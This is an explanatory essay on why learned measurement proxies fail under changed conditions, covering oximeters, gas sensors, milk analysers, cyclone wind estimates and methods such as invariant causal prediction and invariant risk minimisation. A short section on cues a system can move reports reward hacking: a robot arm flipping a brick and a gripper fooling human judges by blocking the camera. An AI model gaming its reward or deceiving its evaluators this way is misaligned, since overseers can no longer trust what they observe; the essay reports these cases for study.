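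The second check could reveal damage or ageing, but not an error that occurred only at the other site, such as one caused by another gas in the air there. The agreement between the sensors makes a large error of that kind less likely, because the researchers had corrected the local sensors differently, using data from the nearest regulatory station. When a fixed sensor's readings differ from those at the nearest station, the sensor alone cannot show whether its calibration has failed or the air at its site really is different. Bringing a second sensor to the site helps distinguish between the two.

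Sensor ageing is harder to avoid. According to *Modelling calibration uncertainty in networks of environmental sensors* (2022), researchers widely agree that low-cost air sensors need regular recalibration in the field, but the difficulty of recalibrating them may be the main obstacle to large networks. The study used sensors on motorcycle taxis, which could park beside fixed stations to compare readings without a special visit. Even with a calibration computed across the whole network, ten-minute averages had an error of about 15 micrograms per cubic metre.

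### Fatty acids in milk

The model in an infrared milk analyser can measure the wrong thing even when the instrument works perfectly, which makes the problem less visible. Different molecules absorb different infrared wavelengths, so a model can learn to estimate the contents of milk from its absorption spectrum. Milk fat contains many fatty acids, and the amount of each in a litre of milk usually rises with total fat. A model can therefore estimate a single fatty acid fairly well by measuring total fat and assuming the usual proportion.

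Eskildsen, Rasmussen and colleagues (2014), in *Quantification of individual fatty acids in bovine milk by infrared spectroscopy*, warn that predictions may rest on the relation between individual fatty acids and total fat, which can change with the cow's breed and feed. Suppose a fatty acid makes up 30% of the fat in the training milk. For milk with 4 grams of fat per 100 grams, a model relying on this relation estimates 1.2 grams of the acid. If a new feed reduces the acid's share to 24%, the true amount is 0.96 grams and the estimate is 25% too high. At 6 grams of fat, the model estimates 1.8 grams when the true amount is 1.44, so the estimate is still 25% too high, but the error has grown from 0.24 to 0.36 grams.

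Correlation, a common way to judge such models, would not reveal this error. If the acid makes up 24% of the fat in every sample from the new herd, the estimates still correlate perfectly with the true amounts. Checking total fat would also miss the error, since the analyser measures that correctly. If one acid's share falls, the share of at least one other must rise, so a model that relies on the old proportions will overestimate some acids and underestimate others.

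Such a proxy can also do well in the training environment when the proportions vary. Let F be the grams of fat per 100 grams of milk, with a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8. Let s be the acid's share of the fat, with a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.02, and suppose that s and F are independent. The true amount of the acid is sF, and its variance is

$$(0.30^2+0.02^2)(4.5^2+0.8^2) - (0.30\times 4.5)^2 \approx 0.066$$

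The estimates of a model that always predicts 0.30F have a variance of 0.3² × 0.8² = 0.0576, so they account for about 87% of the variation in the acid, even though the model detects nothing specific to that acid. If the task were to estimate s, the acid's share of the fat, the same model would give 30% for every sample and account for none of the variation.

In *Quantification of individual fatty acids in bovine milk by infrared spectroscopy* (2014), Eskildsen and colleagues set out to estimate how much the parts of the spectrum associated with total fat and with breed contribute to the predictions. Their 890 samples came from two breeds, with 455 from Holsteins. Breed could serve as a cue in addition to total fat. If the two breeds have different proportions of an acid and the spectrum reveals the breed, a model can apply the right average proportion for each breed without measuring the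 acid in an individual sample.

This approach reveals the proxy before the model fails in use. Researchers can subtract the part of each spectrum that varies with total fat, refit the model and see how much accuracy remains. If almost none does, the original model depended on total fat. They can also separate the fat from the milk before measuring it. Every sample then consists of fat, so the model can't use the amount of fat in the milk as a cue.

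The problem also occurs with protein. Eskildsen, Skov and colleagues (2016) studied 832 milk samples from two breeds in *Quantification of bovine milk protein composition and coagulation properties using infrared spectroscopy*. They attributed successful predictions of individual proteins and of how milk curdles to these traits' correlations with total protein.

### Wind speed in the strongest cyclones

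An estimate can also fail because the quantity takes an extreme value, even if the relation between cue and quantity hasn't changed. Weather agencies often estimate the wind speed of a tropical cyclone from satellite images, since few instruments reach or survive the strongest winds. In the Dvorak technique, which dates from the 1970s, an analyst compares the cloud pattern with a set of standard patterns and gives the storm a number. For a storm with a clear eye, an important cue is the temperature difference between the eye and the cold cloud tops around it. A table then converts the number into a wind speed. The scale ends at 8, which corresponds to about 170 knots, so the technique must underestimate any stronger storm.

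Neural networks don't need such a scale, but training them to reduce average error tends to pull their estimates for extreme cases towards the middle. In the earlier example with two cues, the best weight for cue B alone was 0.8, because part of its variation was noise. Suppose the cloud pattern is as informative about wind speed as cue B was in that example, and the storms in the training data have a mean of 60 knots and a standard deviation of 25. Storms of 135 knots are three standard deviations above the mean, but their average estimate is only 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 standard deviations above it, or 120 knots, which is 15 knots too low. For storms of 35 knots, the average estimate is 40 knots, which is 5 knots too high.

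More images of the same kind would not correct this, since 0.8 is already the best weight for a cue with that much noise. The errors average zero over all the training storms, but in a region with mostly strong storms, most estimates would be too low. The table of distribution shifts lists this kind of change, where different values of the quantity become common. Here it exposes an error that was present from the start. The same effect may partly explain why Martin and colleagues' oximeters read too high at low saturations and too low at high ones.

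*Retrieving Tropical Cyclone Intensity from Climate Reanalysis using Deep Learning* (2025) uses a neural network to estimate wind speed, central pressure and storm size from reanalysis data, which reconstruct past weather by combining observations with a weather model. A few extremely intense storms in the western and eastern Pacific raised the overall error, especially for wind speed and pressure. The study concludes that performance is sensitive to conditions in each ocean basin, because storms of the same intensity can have many different structures. However, some of the differences between basins were not statistically significant.

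The network used reanalysis data, so this is only indirect evidence about estimates from satellite images. The larger errors for intense storms are also not enough to show that the network underestimated them, because the study reports squared error, which is the same for overestimates and underestimates. To address both problems, researchers could train a network on satellite images from all basins but one, then average its signed errors for the strongest storms in the remaining basin. The same design would work with one satellite held out instead of one basin, since satellite instruments differ in resolution and in the wavelengths they record.

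### Which errors would an ordinary test have caught?

Researchers usually test a fitted measurement by setting aside a random part of the data before fitting and calculating the average error on that part. Those held-out data come from the same people, places and period as the training data.

| Measurement | Direction of the error | Does it grow with the quantity? | Would the usual test reveal it? |
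|---|---|---|---|
| Blood oxygen | Readings are higher for darker skin | No, overestimates are worst when oxygen is low | Not from the overall error, only from results split by skin tone and saturation |
| Gas concentration | Either | Yes if the sensor's response weakens, no if only its zero point drifts | No, because the held-out data are from the same place and period |
| A fatty acid in milk | Too high if its share of the fat has fallen, too low if it has risen | Yes, in proportion to total fat | No, if the proportions are the same as in training |
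| Cyclone wind speed | Expected to be too low for the strongest storms | Yes, above the average wind speed | Yes, if it includes enough strong storms and splits signed errors by wind speed |

For the oximeters and the cyclones, the held-out data may already contain the necessary evidence, but the overall average hides it. Researchers can split the results only if they suspect the right variable and have a record of it. Hospitals recorded patients' race but seldom their skin tone, so most early studies had to use race as a stand-in.

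If all the gas sensor or milk samples came from the old conditions, no way of splitting them would be enough to test predictions under new ones. Holding out the final months of a sensor's record, or all the milk from one breed, would be a harder test than holding out a random selection, but it would still cover only changes that had already occurred in the data.

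## Are causal cues safer than correlational ones?

A cue can correlate with a physical quantity because it affects the quantity, because the quantity affects it, or because something else affects both. For example, a heater's setting affects the temperature of a room, and the temperature affects a thermometer's reading. The room's brightness is neither a cause nor an effect of its temperature, but the two correlate wherever sunshine both lights and warms the room. Sunshine is then a confounder.

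Many machine-learning researchers hope that models built on causes will keep working when conditions change. But measurement depends mostly on the effects of the quantity being measured. A pulse oximeter detects how blood affects light, and a car's position in an image is an effect of both the car's distance and the camera's height. If "causal cue" meant only "cause of the quantity", a photograph would contain no causal cues to distance, and preferring causal cues would mean trusting a heater's dial over a thermometer to tell the temperature.

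A more useful question is whether the mechanism linking the cue to the quantity stays the same. That mechanism can change for any of the three cues. A weaker heater changes how much setting 3 warms the room, direct sunlight on the thermometer makes it read higher than the air temperature, and new curtains change how bright the room is at a given temperature.

### When the mechanism is intact and the estimate is still wrong

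Suppose a thermometer's reading X equals the true temperature Y plus random noise with mean 0 and variance 1. In the training data, the temperature has a mean of 20 degrees and a variance of 1, and both temperature and noise follow bell curves. They contribute equally to the spread of the readings, so on average half of any departure from 20 is noise. The best estimate is therefore halfway between the reading and 20:

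$$\hat Y = 20 + \tfrac{1}{2}(X-20)$$

When the true temperature is y, the mean squared error of this estimate is ((y − 20)² + 1)/4. Over the training data, (y − 20)² averages 1, so the error is 0.5. Using the reading itself as the estimate would give an error of 1.0.

In a room at 30 degrees, the same thermometer's readings average 30, but the estimates average 25. The estimates have a mean squared error of 25.25, while the raw reading's is still 1.0. The raw reading is better whenever the true temperature is more than about 1.7 degrees from 20.

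P(X | Y) stays the same but P(Y | X) changes, as happened when the car moved from the city to the motorway. The estimates for the strongest cyclones were too low for the same reason.

Schölkopf and colleagues (2012) used the term "anticausal" for predicting a cause from its effect, rather than an effect from its causes. A model that predicts Y from X needs P(Y | X), which a stable mechanism fixes if X causes Y. If Y causes X, the mechanism fixes only P(X | Y), so P(Y | X) also depends on how common each value of Y is.

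Medical diagnosis is also anticausal, since a disease causes its symptoms. In *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare*, Blaas, Goliński and colleagues (2024) study the case where a third variable influences both the disease and the signal. Body mass index, for example, can contribute to a thickened heart muscle and also affects the electrocardiogram a model might use to diagnose it. They prove that if the distribution of such a variable changes, a model that uses both the signal and the variable remains valid, while a model that uses the signal alone generally does not. In one simulation, the third variable reversed the relation between signal and disease and was present in 40% of the training cases. When it was present in more than 80% of cases, the signal-only model did worse than guessing.

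For the thermometer, the third variable could be the season. If the summer days in the training data have a mean of 30 degrees, a model given the season can estimate halfway between the reading and 30 in summer, which is right on average. However, Blaas and colleagues also found that adding the third variable can make a model less robust if that variable is only spuriously correlated with the disease, so the modeller has to know whether the correlation is spurious.

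### The argument for using causes

According to Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, a causal model's predictions generally work as well under interventions as they did before, while those of a non-causal model can be badly wrong. An intervention is a change that someone or something imposes on a variable from outside. The argument for this runs as follows:

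1. A mechanism produces the quantity from its direct causes, plus noise that is independent of them.
2. The model's inputs include all the direct causes.
3. A change of environment may alter the inputs in any way, but it alters neither the mechanism nor the noise.
4. Therefore, for given values of the causes, the distribution of the quantity is the same in every environment.
5. Therefore, a model fitted to the causes in one environment is also correct in another.

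The first four steps are sound if the premises are true. The fifth also requires that the causes take values similar to those in training, or that the fitted formula has the same form as the mechanism. A model that learned how a heater behaves at settings 1 to 3 might still be wrong about setting 6.

Peters and colleagues turn this argument into invariant causal prediction, a procedure for finding causes using data from several environments. For every possible set of input variables, the procedure fits a regression to the pooled data and calculates the residuals, which are the differences between the true and predicted values. It accepts the set if the residuals look the same in every environment, for example if their means and variances do not differ significantly. It then keeps only the variables that occur in every accepted set. If the premises hold, the full set of direct causes passes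 the test with high probability, so a variable that all the accepted sets share is very probably a cause.

Suppose an engineer applies this procedure to three buildings, with the heater setting, the outdoor temperature and a wall thermometer as candidate variables. The heater setting and outdoor temperature together pass the test. If the three thermometers are identical, all three variables together also pass. The procedure keeps only the variables common to both sets, so it drops the thermometer, even though the thermometer is probably the best cue to the room's temperature. That result is correct for a method for finding causes, but the method would be a poor way to choose a measuring instrument.

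In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about skin cancer. If a symptom is related to the disease in the same way in two groups of patients, using it alongside the causes can improve predictions without making them less stable. They also note that invariant causal prediction often returns no variables, or only a few of the true causes, because of confounding or because the environments are too similar. If the three buildings all had the same distribution of temperatures, even a model with no inputs would pass the test, so no variable would be in every accepted set and the method would return none.

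Training data alone is not enough to determine whether a set of variables will remain stable in a new environment. Kostin and colleagues therefore study how much a few reference measurements from that environment help in choosing among several candidate sets. For linear regression, the number of measurements needed to identify the best set is roughly proportional to log(m)/Δ, where m is the number of candidates and Δ is the gap in mean squared error between the best set and the others. Large shifts tend to create large gaps, so causal knowledge is most useful when conditions change a lot. When the gap is too small for the number of measurements, no algorithm can reliably benefit from the better set.

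### Causes against all available variables

The best-known test of the argument went against causal models. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) collected 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, and used existing research to decide which variables caused the outcome. For diabetes, for example, they counted education and former smoking as causes and high blood pressure as an effect. Obesity was only arguably a cause, because diabetes treatment can also lead to weight gain. They trained about 42,000 models on different sets of variables and tested them in new environments, such as another group of patients.

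In all 16 tasks, models with all the variables were the most accurate in both the training environment and the new one, within the margin of error. The accuracy of models restricted to causes usually fell at least as much in the new environment as that of the models with all the variables, and in seven tasks the restricted models did little more than predict the most common answer. In the five tasks that included clear effects of the outcome, adding those effects to the causes improved accuracy in the new environment. Nastl and Hardt also tried invariant causal prediction on six tasks, and it identified causes in only one.

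These results mostly show that the theory's premises fail in such data. In the two tasks about intensive-care patients, only 5 of 7,491 variables counted as clear causes, and those five are very unlikely to be all the direct causes of a patient's death or length of stay. Nastl and Hardt say their findings do not contradict the theory, which guarantees that causes give the lowest worst-case error when interventions can be arbitrarily large. Their simulations confirmed that causes are the best choice only after a strong shift.

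*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) re-examined three of the tasks with the largest gaps. Several variables labelled as causes, such as place of birth and race in the income-prediction task, were among those whose relation to the outcome shifted most between environments. For many of the other variables, that relation hardly shifted. Either some of the labels were wrong or unmeasured confounders were distorting the relations, and in both cases it is unsurprising that using all the variables worked better.

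To show when causal variables predict better, Machlanski and colleagues simulated an outcome y from a "causal" variable x and several "non-causal" variables, then reversed the sign of the non-causal variables' contribution in the test data. With one variable of each kind, weights of 1, and a variance of 1 for each variable and the noise, a model that uses both variables has a mean squared error of 1 before the reversal and 5 after it. A model that uses only x has an error of 2 in both cases. But the simulation generates y from the "non-causal" variables as well as from x, so by the usual definition they are causes too. The simulation therefore shows that a stable link is safer than one that reverses, whether or not the variables are causal.

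### Hidden confounders

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues attribute Nastl and Hardt's results to unmeasured confounders in both the 2025 and ICLR 2026 versions of *When Shift Happens*. When a hidden variable shifts, P(Y | X) can stay fixed if the variable influences only the inputs, but can change if it also influences the outcome, even though every mechanism is intact.

A heater shows how a genuine cause can mislead in this way. Suppose each step on the dial warms a room by 1 degree. On a mild day, the occupants use settings 1, 2 and 3, which give 21, 22 and 23 degrees. On a cold day, they use settings 4, 5 and 6, which give 17, 18 and 19 degrees. A straight line fitted to all six points falls by 0.8 degrees per step. The line predicts 22 degrees for setting 1, but on a cold day that setting would give only 14. Outdoor temperature is the hidden confounder because it affects both the room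 and the setting people choose.

Simpson's paradox occurs when a trend holds within each group but reverses in the pooled data. Reddy and colleagues simulated data with this pattern, and ordinary regression learned the wrong direction for the trend. Several methods designed to find stable relations also learned the wrong direction, including invariant risk minimisation, which the next section explains.

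Regression recovered the right direction once the model also received a summary of the inputs in each environment. In the heater example, this could be the day's average setting, which is 2 on the mild day and 5 on the cold one. The average indicates the weather, but it would fail in a house whose occupants prefer high settings even on mild days. An outdoor thermometer would be better. A model restricted to causes would exclude its reading because it does not warm or cool the room, but the reading provides information about the weather that the model lacks. Reddy and colleagues likewise found that adding a variable related to the hidden confounder improved predictions further.

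Whether such a variable helps depends on what it stands in for. *Causal Information Splitting* (Mazaheri, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2023) analyses the case where all the causes and effects of the outcome are hidden and the model sees only imperfect signs of them. If the environment changes a hidden cause, a sign of that cause makes the model more stable because it carries information about the change. In the paper's simplified model, a sign that reveals the hidden cause 80% of the time removes 80% of the environment's remaining influence on the outcome. If the environment alters a hidden effect directly, signs of that effect make the model less stable. The outdoor thermometer is a sign of a cause, while a wall thermometer that sometimes hangs in the sun is an effect that the environment alters directly.

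### Do these results apply to physical measurement?

All of Nastl and Hardt's tasks concern people or institutions, and they leave open whether other kinds of data would give the same result. Their main comparison seldom arises in measurement, because the inputs of most instruments contain no causes of the quantity being measured. For example, a camera system that estimates distance would have no inputs left to fit if it were restricted to the causes of distance.

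Physical shifts can also be much larger and more abrupt than those in the social data. Machlanski and colleagues found that many relations in the social data barely changed between environments, which favours using every cue, causal or not. Raising a camera by 0.76 metres shortens every distance estimate based purely on vertical position by about a third. In physical problems, the mechanism is also often known in advance. Engineers know how camera height enters the distance formula and can provide the height as an input, as Koledić and colleagues did, but nobody has a comparable formula for income.

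Hidden variables are also a problem in physical measurement. A gas sensor's signal may depend on humidity that nobody recorded, and a cow's feed can change the share of a fatty acid in its milk without changing total fat. The social data are weak evidence on whether causes or effects make better cues for measurement, but they give good reason to expect that discarding an informative cue will reduce accuracy, especially when the shift is mild.

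### How far can a cue weaken before it should go?

The two-cue example in the section on cue choice shows how much the error grows when a model leaves out cue B. Cue A had noise variance 1, cue B had noise variance 0.25, and the fitted weights were 1/6 and 2/3. The mean squared error was 0.17 with both cues and 0.5 for a model fitted to A alone.

Suppose that in a new environment B equals kY plus its noise, where k is its slope. The slope was 1 in training, and a lower value means that B responds less to the quantity, like an ageing gas sensor. If the noise stays at 0.25, the error of the old model becomes

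$$\text{MSE} = \left(\tfrac{5}{6}-\tfrac{2}{3}k\right)^2 + \tfrac{5}{36}$$

This reaches 0.5 when k is about 0.35. Until B has lost about 65% of its response, keeping it is therefore better than dropping it, even though the model still uses the old weights.

The break-even point depends on how the noise changes. The earlier calculation, in which B lost its link to Y entirely, kept B's total variance at 1.25 by replacing the lost signal with noise. If the total variance is again held at 1.25, the error is 46/36 − 10k/9, which reaches 0.5 when k is 0.70.

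| Slope of B | Error if B's noise stays the same | Error if B's total variance stays the same | Error with A alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.00 | 0.83 | 1.28 | 0.50 |

At a slope of 0.50, B should be kept if its noise is unchanged and dropped if its total variance is unchanged. Calculating B's total variance in the new environment would distinguish the two cases, and doing so requires no true values of Y.

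### Learning when to keep a cue

*Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (Zuo and Wang, 2026) uses this kind of evidence to choose cues automatically. In its main example, the outcome Y is C₁ + C₂ plus noise, and a cue X is C₁ − C₂ plus noise. C₁, C₂ and both noise terms are independent with variance 1. The model is given C₂ and X but not C₁. X carries information about the missing cause C₁, although it does not cause Y.

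A model that uses only C₂ has a mean squared error of 2, which comes from C₁ and the noise in Y. A model trained on both C₂ and X in undisturbed conditions has an error of 1.5. If extra noise of variance w disturbs X, the second model's error rises to 1.5 + w/4, so X is worth keeping as long as w is below 2. The disturbance also raises the variance of X from 3 to 3 + w. If nothing else changes, the model without X therefore has the lower error when the variance of X exceeds 5.

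Zuo and Wang's method learns such rules from data. It first fits a separate model for each set of input variables, using data pooled from all the training environments. For each environment, it then records each model's errors and summary statistics of the inputs, such as their variances and correlations. It uses these records to learn which model tends to do best for which statistics. In a new environment, it can calculate the statistics and choose a model from a batch of inputs, without reference measurements. It can learn to drop a cue only if that cue failed in some of the training environments.

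In simulations of the example, the method's average error was 2.11, compared with 2.29 for always using X and 3.38 for never using it. When outcomes were very noisy and there were few training environments, the method did worse than always using X.

Results on real data were mixed. One task was to predict hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., from four weather variables, with each of 730 days as an environment. The method had a mean squared error of 33.8 on a transformed rental count, compared with 35.1 for ordinary regression. Invariant causal prediction accepted no set of variables, so it could only predict the average, with an error of 47.4. A more flexible method, which adjusts the weight of every variable to the day's summary, had the lowest error, at 30.4.

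That flexibility can cause large errors outside the range of the training data. On a second task, predicting income in US states, the flexible method and Zuo and Wang's method were almost equally accurate, and both were only slightly better than ordinary regression. When the flexible method used a simpler, fixed summary, its error in Alaska was 24.1, compared with 0.8 for ordinary regression, because Alaska's summary was far outside the training range. With the same summary, Zuo and Wang's method had an error of 0.9 there. The version they used for this task applies one linear model to every state and can only shrink the weights of its variables, not enlarge or reverse them.

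Some pairs of shifts change the inputs in the same way, so no method that uses only the inputs can tell them apart. In the example, adding noise of variance 4 to either the hidden cause C₁ or the cue X raises the variance of X from 3 to 7 and leaves everything else about the inputs unchanged.

| Extra noise of variance 4 in | Variance of X | Error using C₂ and X | Error using only C₂ | Better choice |
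|---|---|---|---|---|
| the hidden cause C₁ | 7 | 2.5 | 6 | keep X |
| the cue X | 7 | 2.5 | 2 | drop X |

The same problem arises when an average shifts. If a wall thermometer's readings all rise by 5 degrees, the room may have become warmer or the thermometer may have drifted. The readings are the same in both cases but can be trusted only in the first. Zuo and Wang conclude that telling such cases apart requires information from outside the inputs, such as which changes are possible.

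### Cues that the system itself can move

In all these examples, conditions changed for reasons unrelated to the estimate. A system that acts on the world can also change a cue, and training may reward it for doing so.

Popov and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to stack one brick on another, with a reward based on the height of the first brick's underside. Once stacked, that brick's underside would be about one brick's height above the table. The arm learned to flip the brick over instead, which raised the original underside to about the same height.

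Christiano and colleagues (2017) had people judge a simulated robot's behaviour from video and trained the robot on those judgments. A gripper that was supposed to grasp an object instead moved between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to be holding the object. The judges were in effect estimating depth from a single viewpoint, from which a gripper around an object can look the same as a gripper in front of it. A second camera at the side would have shown the gap.

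In both cases, the cue was an effect of the desired result, and the system produced the cue in another way. The original mechanism was intact, since stacking a brick still raises its underside. Suppose that in early trials the underside reached the right height 100 times, 95 through stacking and 5 through flipping. Height would then be an excellent cue that the brick had been stacked. If training makes flips far more common because they are easier and earn the same reward, height becomes almost useless as a cue, even though the physics of the bricks has not changed.

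An ordinary change of environment may not expose a cue's weaknesses, but training on a reward based on the cue tends to, because any easy way of changing the cue without changing the quantity earns as much reward as changing the quantity itself.

Causal cues have an advantage when a controller is rewarded for changing the cue. A controller rewarded for a high thermometer reading could warm the thermometer and leave the room cold. If it were rewarded for a high heater setting instead, it would have to turn up the heater, which would warm the room as long as the heater worked. The setting would still be a poor measure of the room's temperature, because the temperature also depends on the weather.

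## Can training make a proxy hold under new conditions?

Engineers have four main ways to train a more stable proxy. They can balance the training data, penalise relations that differ between environments, rewrite the inputs, or vary the conditions under which they collect or simulate the data. All four require some knowledge of what will change.

### Balancing the data

Xu and colleagues used webcam photographs in which most cameras cover only part of the temperature range. A camera in a cold place may have thousands of pictures from freezing days and none from hot ones. Xu and colleagues use the term "deep spurious regression" for the resulting problem of learning a continuous quantity, here temperature, from data in which it is correlated with some attribute, here the camera.

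For classification, a common remedy is to group the training examples by combination of class and attribute, and give more weight to examples from small groups. Temperature has no natural groups, so engineers have to divide it into bins. A method built for classes then treats 19 and 20 degrees, if they fall in neighboring bins, as no more alike than 19 and −10. Weighting also can't help with the many combinations of camera and bin that contain no pictures.

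Xu and colleagues therefore smooth the counts before computing the weights. For a picture from camera a with temperature y in bin b, the weight is

$$w = \frac{1}{\hat p_a(y)^{\alpha}\;\tilde n_{b,a}^{\,\alpha}}$$

Here p̂ is how common temperatures near y are among that camera's pictures, and ñ is the average number of pictures in the bin across all cameras, with similar cameras weighted more heavily. The exponent α sets the strength of the correction. Cameras are similar if their temperatures have similar distributions or, in another version, if the network represents their pictures similarly.

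Suppose a camera has 4 pictures in a bin and a similar camera has 100. If their shares in the average are 0.7 and 0.3, the smoothed count is 32.8. With α = 0.5, this part of the weight is about a third of what the raw count of 4 would give. Training can then put more emphasis on rare pictures that have no similar ones.

The table shows mean absolute errors in degrees Celsius. A well-covered range has more than 100 training pictures from the camera in question, and a missing range has none.

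| Training method | Well-covered ranges | Missing ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.27 | 5.22 |
| Weights inversely proportional to frequency | 4.03 | 5.13 |
| Square root of those weights | 2.34 | 4.75 |
| Xu and colleagues' weights (their best version for missing ranges) | 2.33 | 4.74 |
| Rank-N-Contrast | 2.42 | 4.71 |
| Hiding the camera's identity (DANN) | 2.57 | 5.56 |

Rank-N-Contrast, an earlier method, performs best on missing ranges, but its lead over Xu and colleagues' weights and the simple square-root weights is within the variation between training runs. It trains a network to arrange its internal representations in the order of the quantity and does not explicitly model the camera.

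Even the best method reduces the error in missing ranges by only about half a degree, a sixth of the gap in error between missing and well-covered ranges. The shortcut may not cause all of that gap, because the temperatures a camera never recorded are often extreme and hard to estimate from any picture. But the gain is also small because weighting only changes how much each existing picture counts. It can't add pictures of hot days from a camera that has recorded only cold ones, so a model has to infer how those days would look from other cameras' pictures.

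DANN trains the network to remove information about which camera took the picture. This made the estimates worse in both columns, probably because a camera's location is real evidence of the temperature, as when a picture from a desert usually shows a warm day.

Smoothing helped more in a test of estimating people's ages from photographs. Xu and colleagues removed some age ranges from the training data, including the extremes. At the extreme ages, their weights reduced the mean error from 25.7 to 20.9 years, a clear improvement that still left a very large error.

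The weights also require a label for the misleading attribute, so engineers must already suspect that it is misleading. The training and test pictures came from the same 47 cameras, so the results don't show how any of these methods would perform at a new site.

### Penalising unstable relations

Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses differences between training environments to find out which cues are unstable. It resembles invariant causal prediction, but it learns its own features from raw inputs such as images instead of choosing from a list of variables. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, write the practical version of the objective as

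$$\min_{\Phi,\beta}\;\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e}\Big[R_e(\Phi,\beta)+\lambda\,\big\lVert\nabla_{\beta}R_e(\Phi,\beta)\big\rVert^2\Big]$$

The function Φ turns the input into features, β contains the weights that turn the features into an estimate, R_e is the average error in environment e, and E is the number of environments. The gradient ∇R_e measures how quickly the error changes as the weights change. It is zero when the weights are the best for that environment, so the penalty favours features for which a single set of weights is best in every environment. A larger λ makes the penalty stronger.

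For example, suppose a model estimates a quantity with variance 1 from the two cues in the earlier sections. Cue A has a noise variance of 1 in both training environments, while cue B has a noise variance of 0.25 in the first and 4 in the second. The best weight for A alone is 0.5 in both environments, so its penalty is zero. The best weight for B alone is 0.8 in the first environment and 0.2 in the second, and ordinary training on equal amounts of data from both gives a weight of 0.32. At that weight, the gradients are −1.2 and +1.2. They cancel in ordinary training, but the penalty squares each gradient, so it is 1.44 in each environment. If λ is large enough, the model drops B, even though using both cues would reduce its training error from 0.50 to 0.40.

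However, this penalty can also apply to a physical instrument that works properly. Suppose two buildings have identical thermometers with a noise variance of 1 and the same average temperature, but the temperature variance is 4 in one building and 1 in the other. The best estimate of the true temperature multiplies the reading's departure from the average by 0.8 in the first building and 0.5 in the second. The objective penalises the thermometer, although it works equally well in both buildings, because P(Y | X) changes with how common each temperature is.

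Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that the method also fails when there are too few training environments. They studied classification with stable features, whose relation to the answer is the same in every environment, and unstable features, whose relation varies. With linear models and unlimited data, the method finds the stable features if there are more training environments than unstable features. Otherwise it relies on unstable features, and a classifier that uses only those can have a lower training error than the best one that uses only stable features.

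With too few training environments, an unstable cue can look stable. Suppose thermometer C reads 2 degrees too high and thermometer D reads 2 degrees too low in one building, and the errors are reversed in another. The average of C and D is exactly right in both buildings, so it looks like a stable cue. But in a third building, where both read 2 degrees too high, the average is also 2 degrees too high. When there are more unstable cues than buildings, some combination of them will usually look stable in this way. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data such as images to contain far more unstable features than there are training environments, so even 47 cameras could be too few.

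"The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization" proves that a nonlinear model can nearly minimise the method's penalised objective and behave almost perfectly in training, yet act like an ordinarily trained model in a sufficiently different environment. If the unstable features' correlation with the answer reverses there, the model's accuracy is close to zero. The proof shows that such a model exists, but not that training will always find it.

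Invariant risk minimisation has also performed poorly in experiments. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) found that the practical version can generalise worse than ordinary training. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) includes an artificial regression task, which is closer to measurement than most tests of the method. A reference model that used only the stable information had a test error of 0.46. Ordinary training had an error of 0.16 on the training data but 1.37 on the test data. Invariant risk minimisation had a test error of 0.62 with one optimisation procedure and 1.00 with another.

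The error of 1.00 was the same in training and testing, which suggests that the model had learned to ignore its inputs. In the classification tasks, the same procedure had an error of 0.69 throughout, which is the error from always giving two classes equal probability. A model that ignores its inputs can satisfy the penalty perfectly because the relation between its output and the answer never changes. The paper's own method reached 0.46 on the regression task, but only on artificial data.

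More recent papers still report problems with the original method. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) concludes that its most widely used form does not reliably find stable relations and can overfit to spurious features. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) cites a 2021 case study in which the method barely improved on ordinary training when tested on realistic language data. Xu and colleagues did not test the method on the webcam photographs, so its effect on those temperature errors is unknown. Given these results, it would be unwise to rely on the penalty to keep a measurement reliable without testing it in a new environment.

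### Rewriting the inputs

When engineers understand the physics of a coming change, they can replace an unstable input with one whose relation to the quantity should stay the same. *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning* (Beucler, Gentine and colleagues, 2021) does this for networks that estimate how storms and other small-scale processes heat and moisten the air. Global climate models divide the atmosphere into columns about 100 kilometres wide, which is too wide to represent individual clouds, so a network estimates the clouds' combined effect from conditions such as temperature and humidity. A network trained on the present climate may fail in a warmer one.

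One of the inputs is specific humidity, the mass of water vapour in a kilogram of air. Near sea level, air with about 15 grams per kilogram is saturated at 20 degrees but only about 60% saturated at 28 degrees, where saturation requires about 24 grams. A network that uses specific humidity as a proxy for how close air is to forming cloud will therefore be wrong after warming. The network also receives the temperature, so it could in principle calculate the saturation point, but it would have to do so for temperatures and humidities that were not in its training data.

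Beucler and colleagues replaced specific humidity with relative humidity, the amount of vapour as a share of the saturation amount. Relative humidity stays mostly between 0 and 100% in any climate. They replaced temperature with the buoyancy that air rising from near the surface would have at each height. They also rescaled the heat carried by evaporation according to how far the air near the surface is from saturation, so the result depends mainly on wind speed and air density.

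Networks were trained on a simulated planet covered by ocean, then tested on a version 8 degrees warmer and on planets with continents. The table gives the mean squared errors in W² m⁻⁴.

| Training simulation | Test simulation | Network, original inputs | Network, rewritten inputs | Linear regression, original inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold ocean planet | Same conditions | 172 | 169 | 288 |
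| Cold ocean planet | Ocean planet 8 degrees warmer | 2,167 | 422 | 759 |
| Cold ocean planet | Equally cold planet with continents | 1,098 | 297 | 242 |
| Warm ocean planet | Equally warm planet with continents | 1,354 | 1,241 | 507 |

After taking square roots, the typical error rises with warming from about 13 to 47 watts per square metre with the original inputs, but only to about 21 with the rewritten ones. A network trained on the warm ocean planet has an error of about 19 there. So most of the increase with the rewritten inputs is probably because the warm climate is harder to predict, not because the network fails to generalise.

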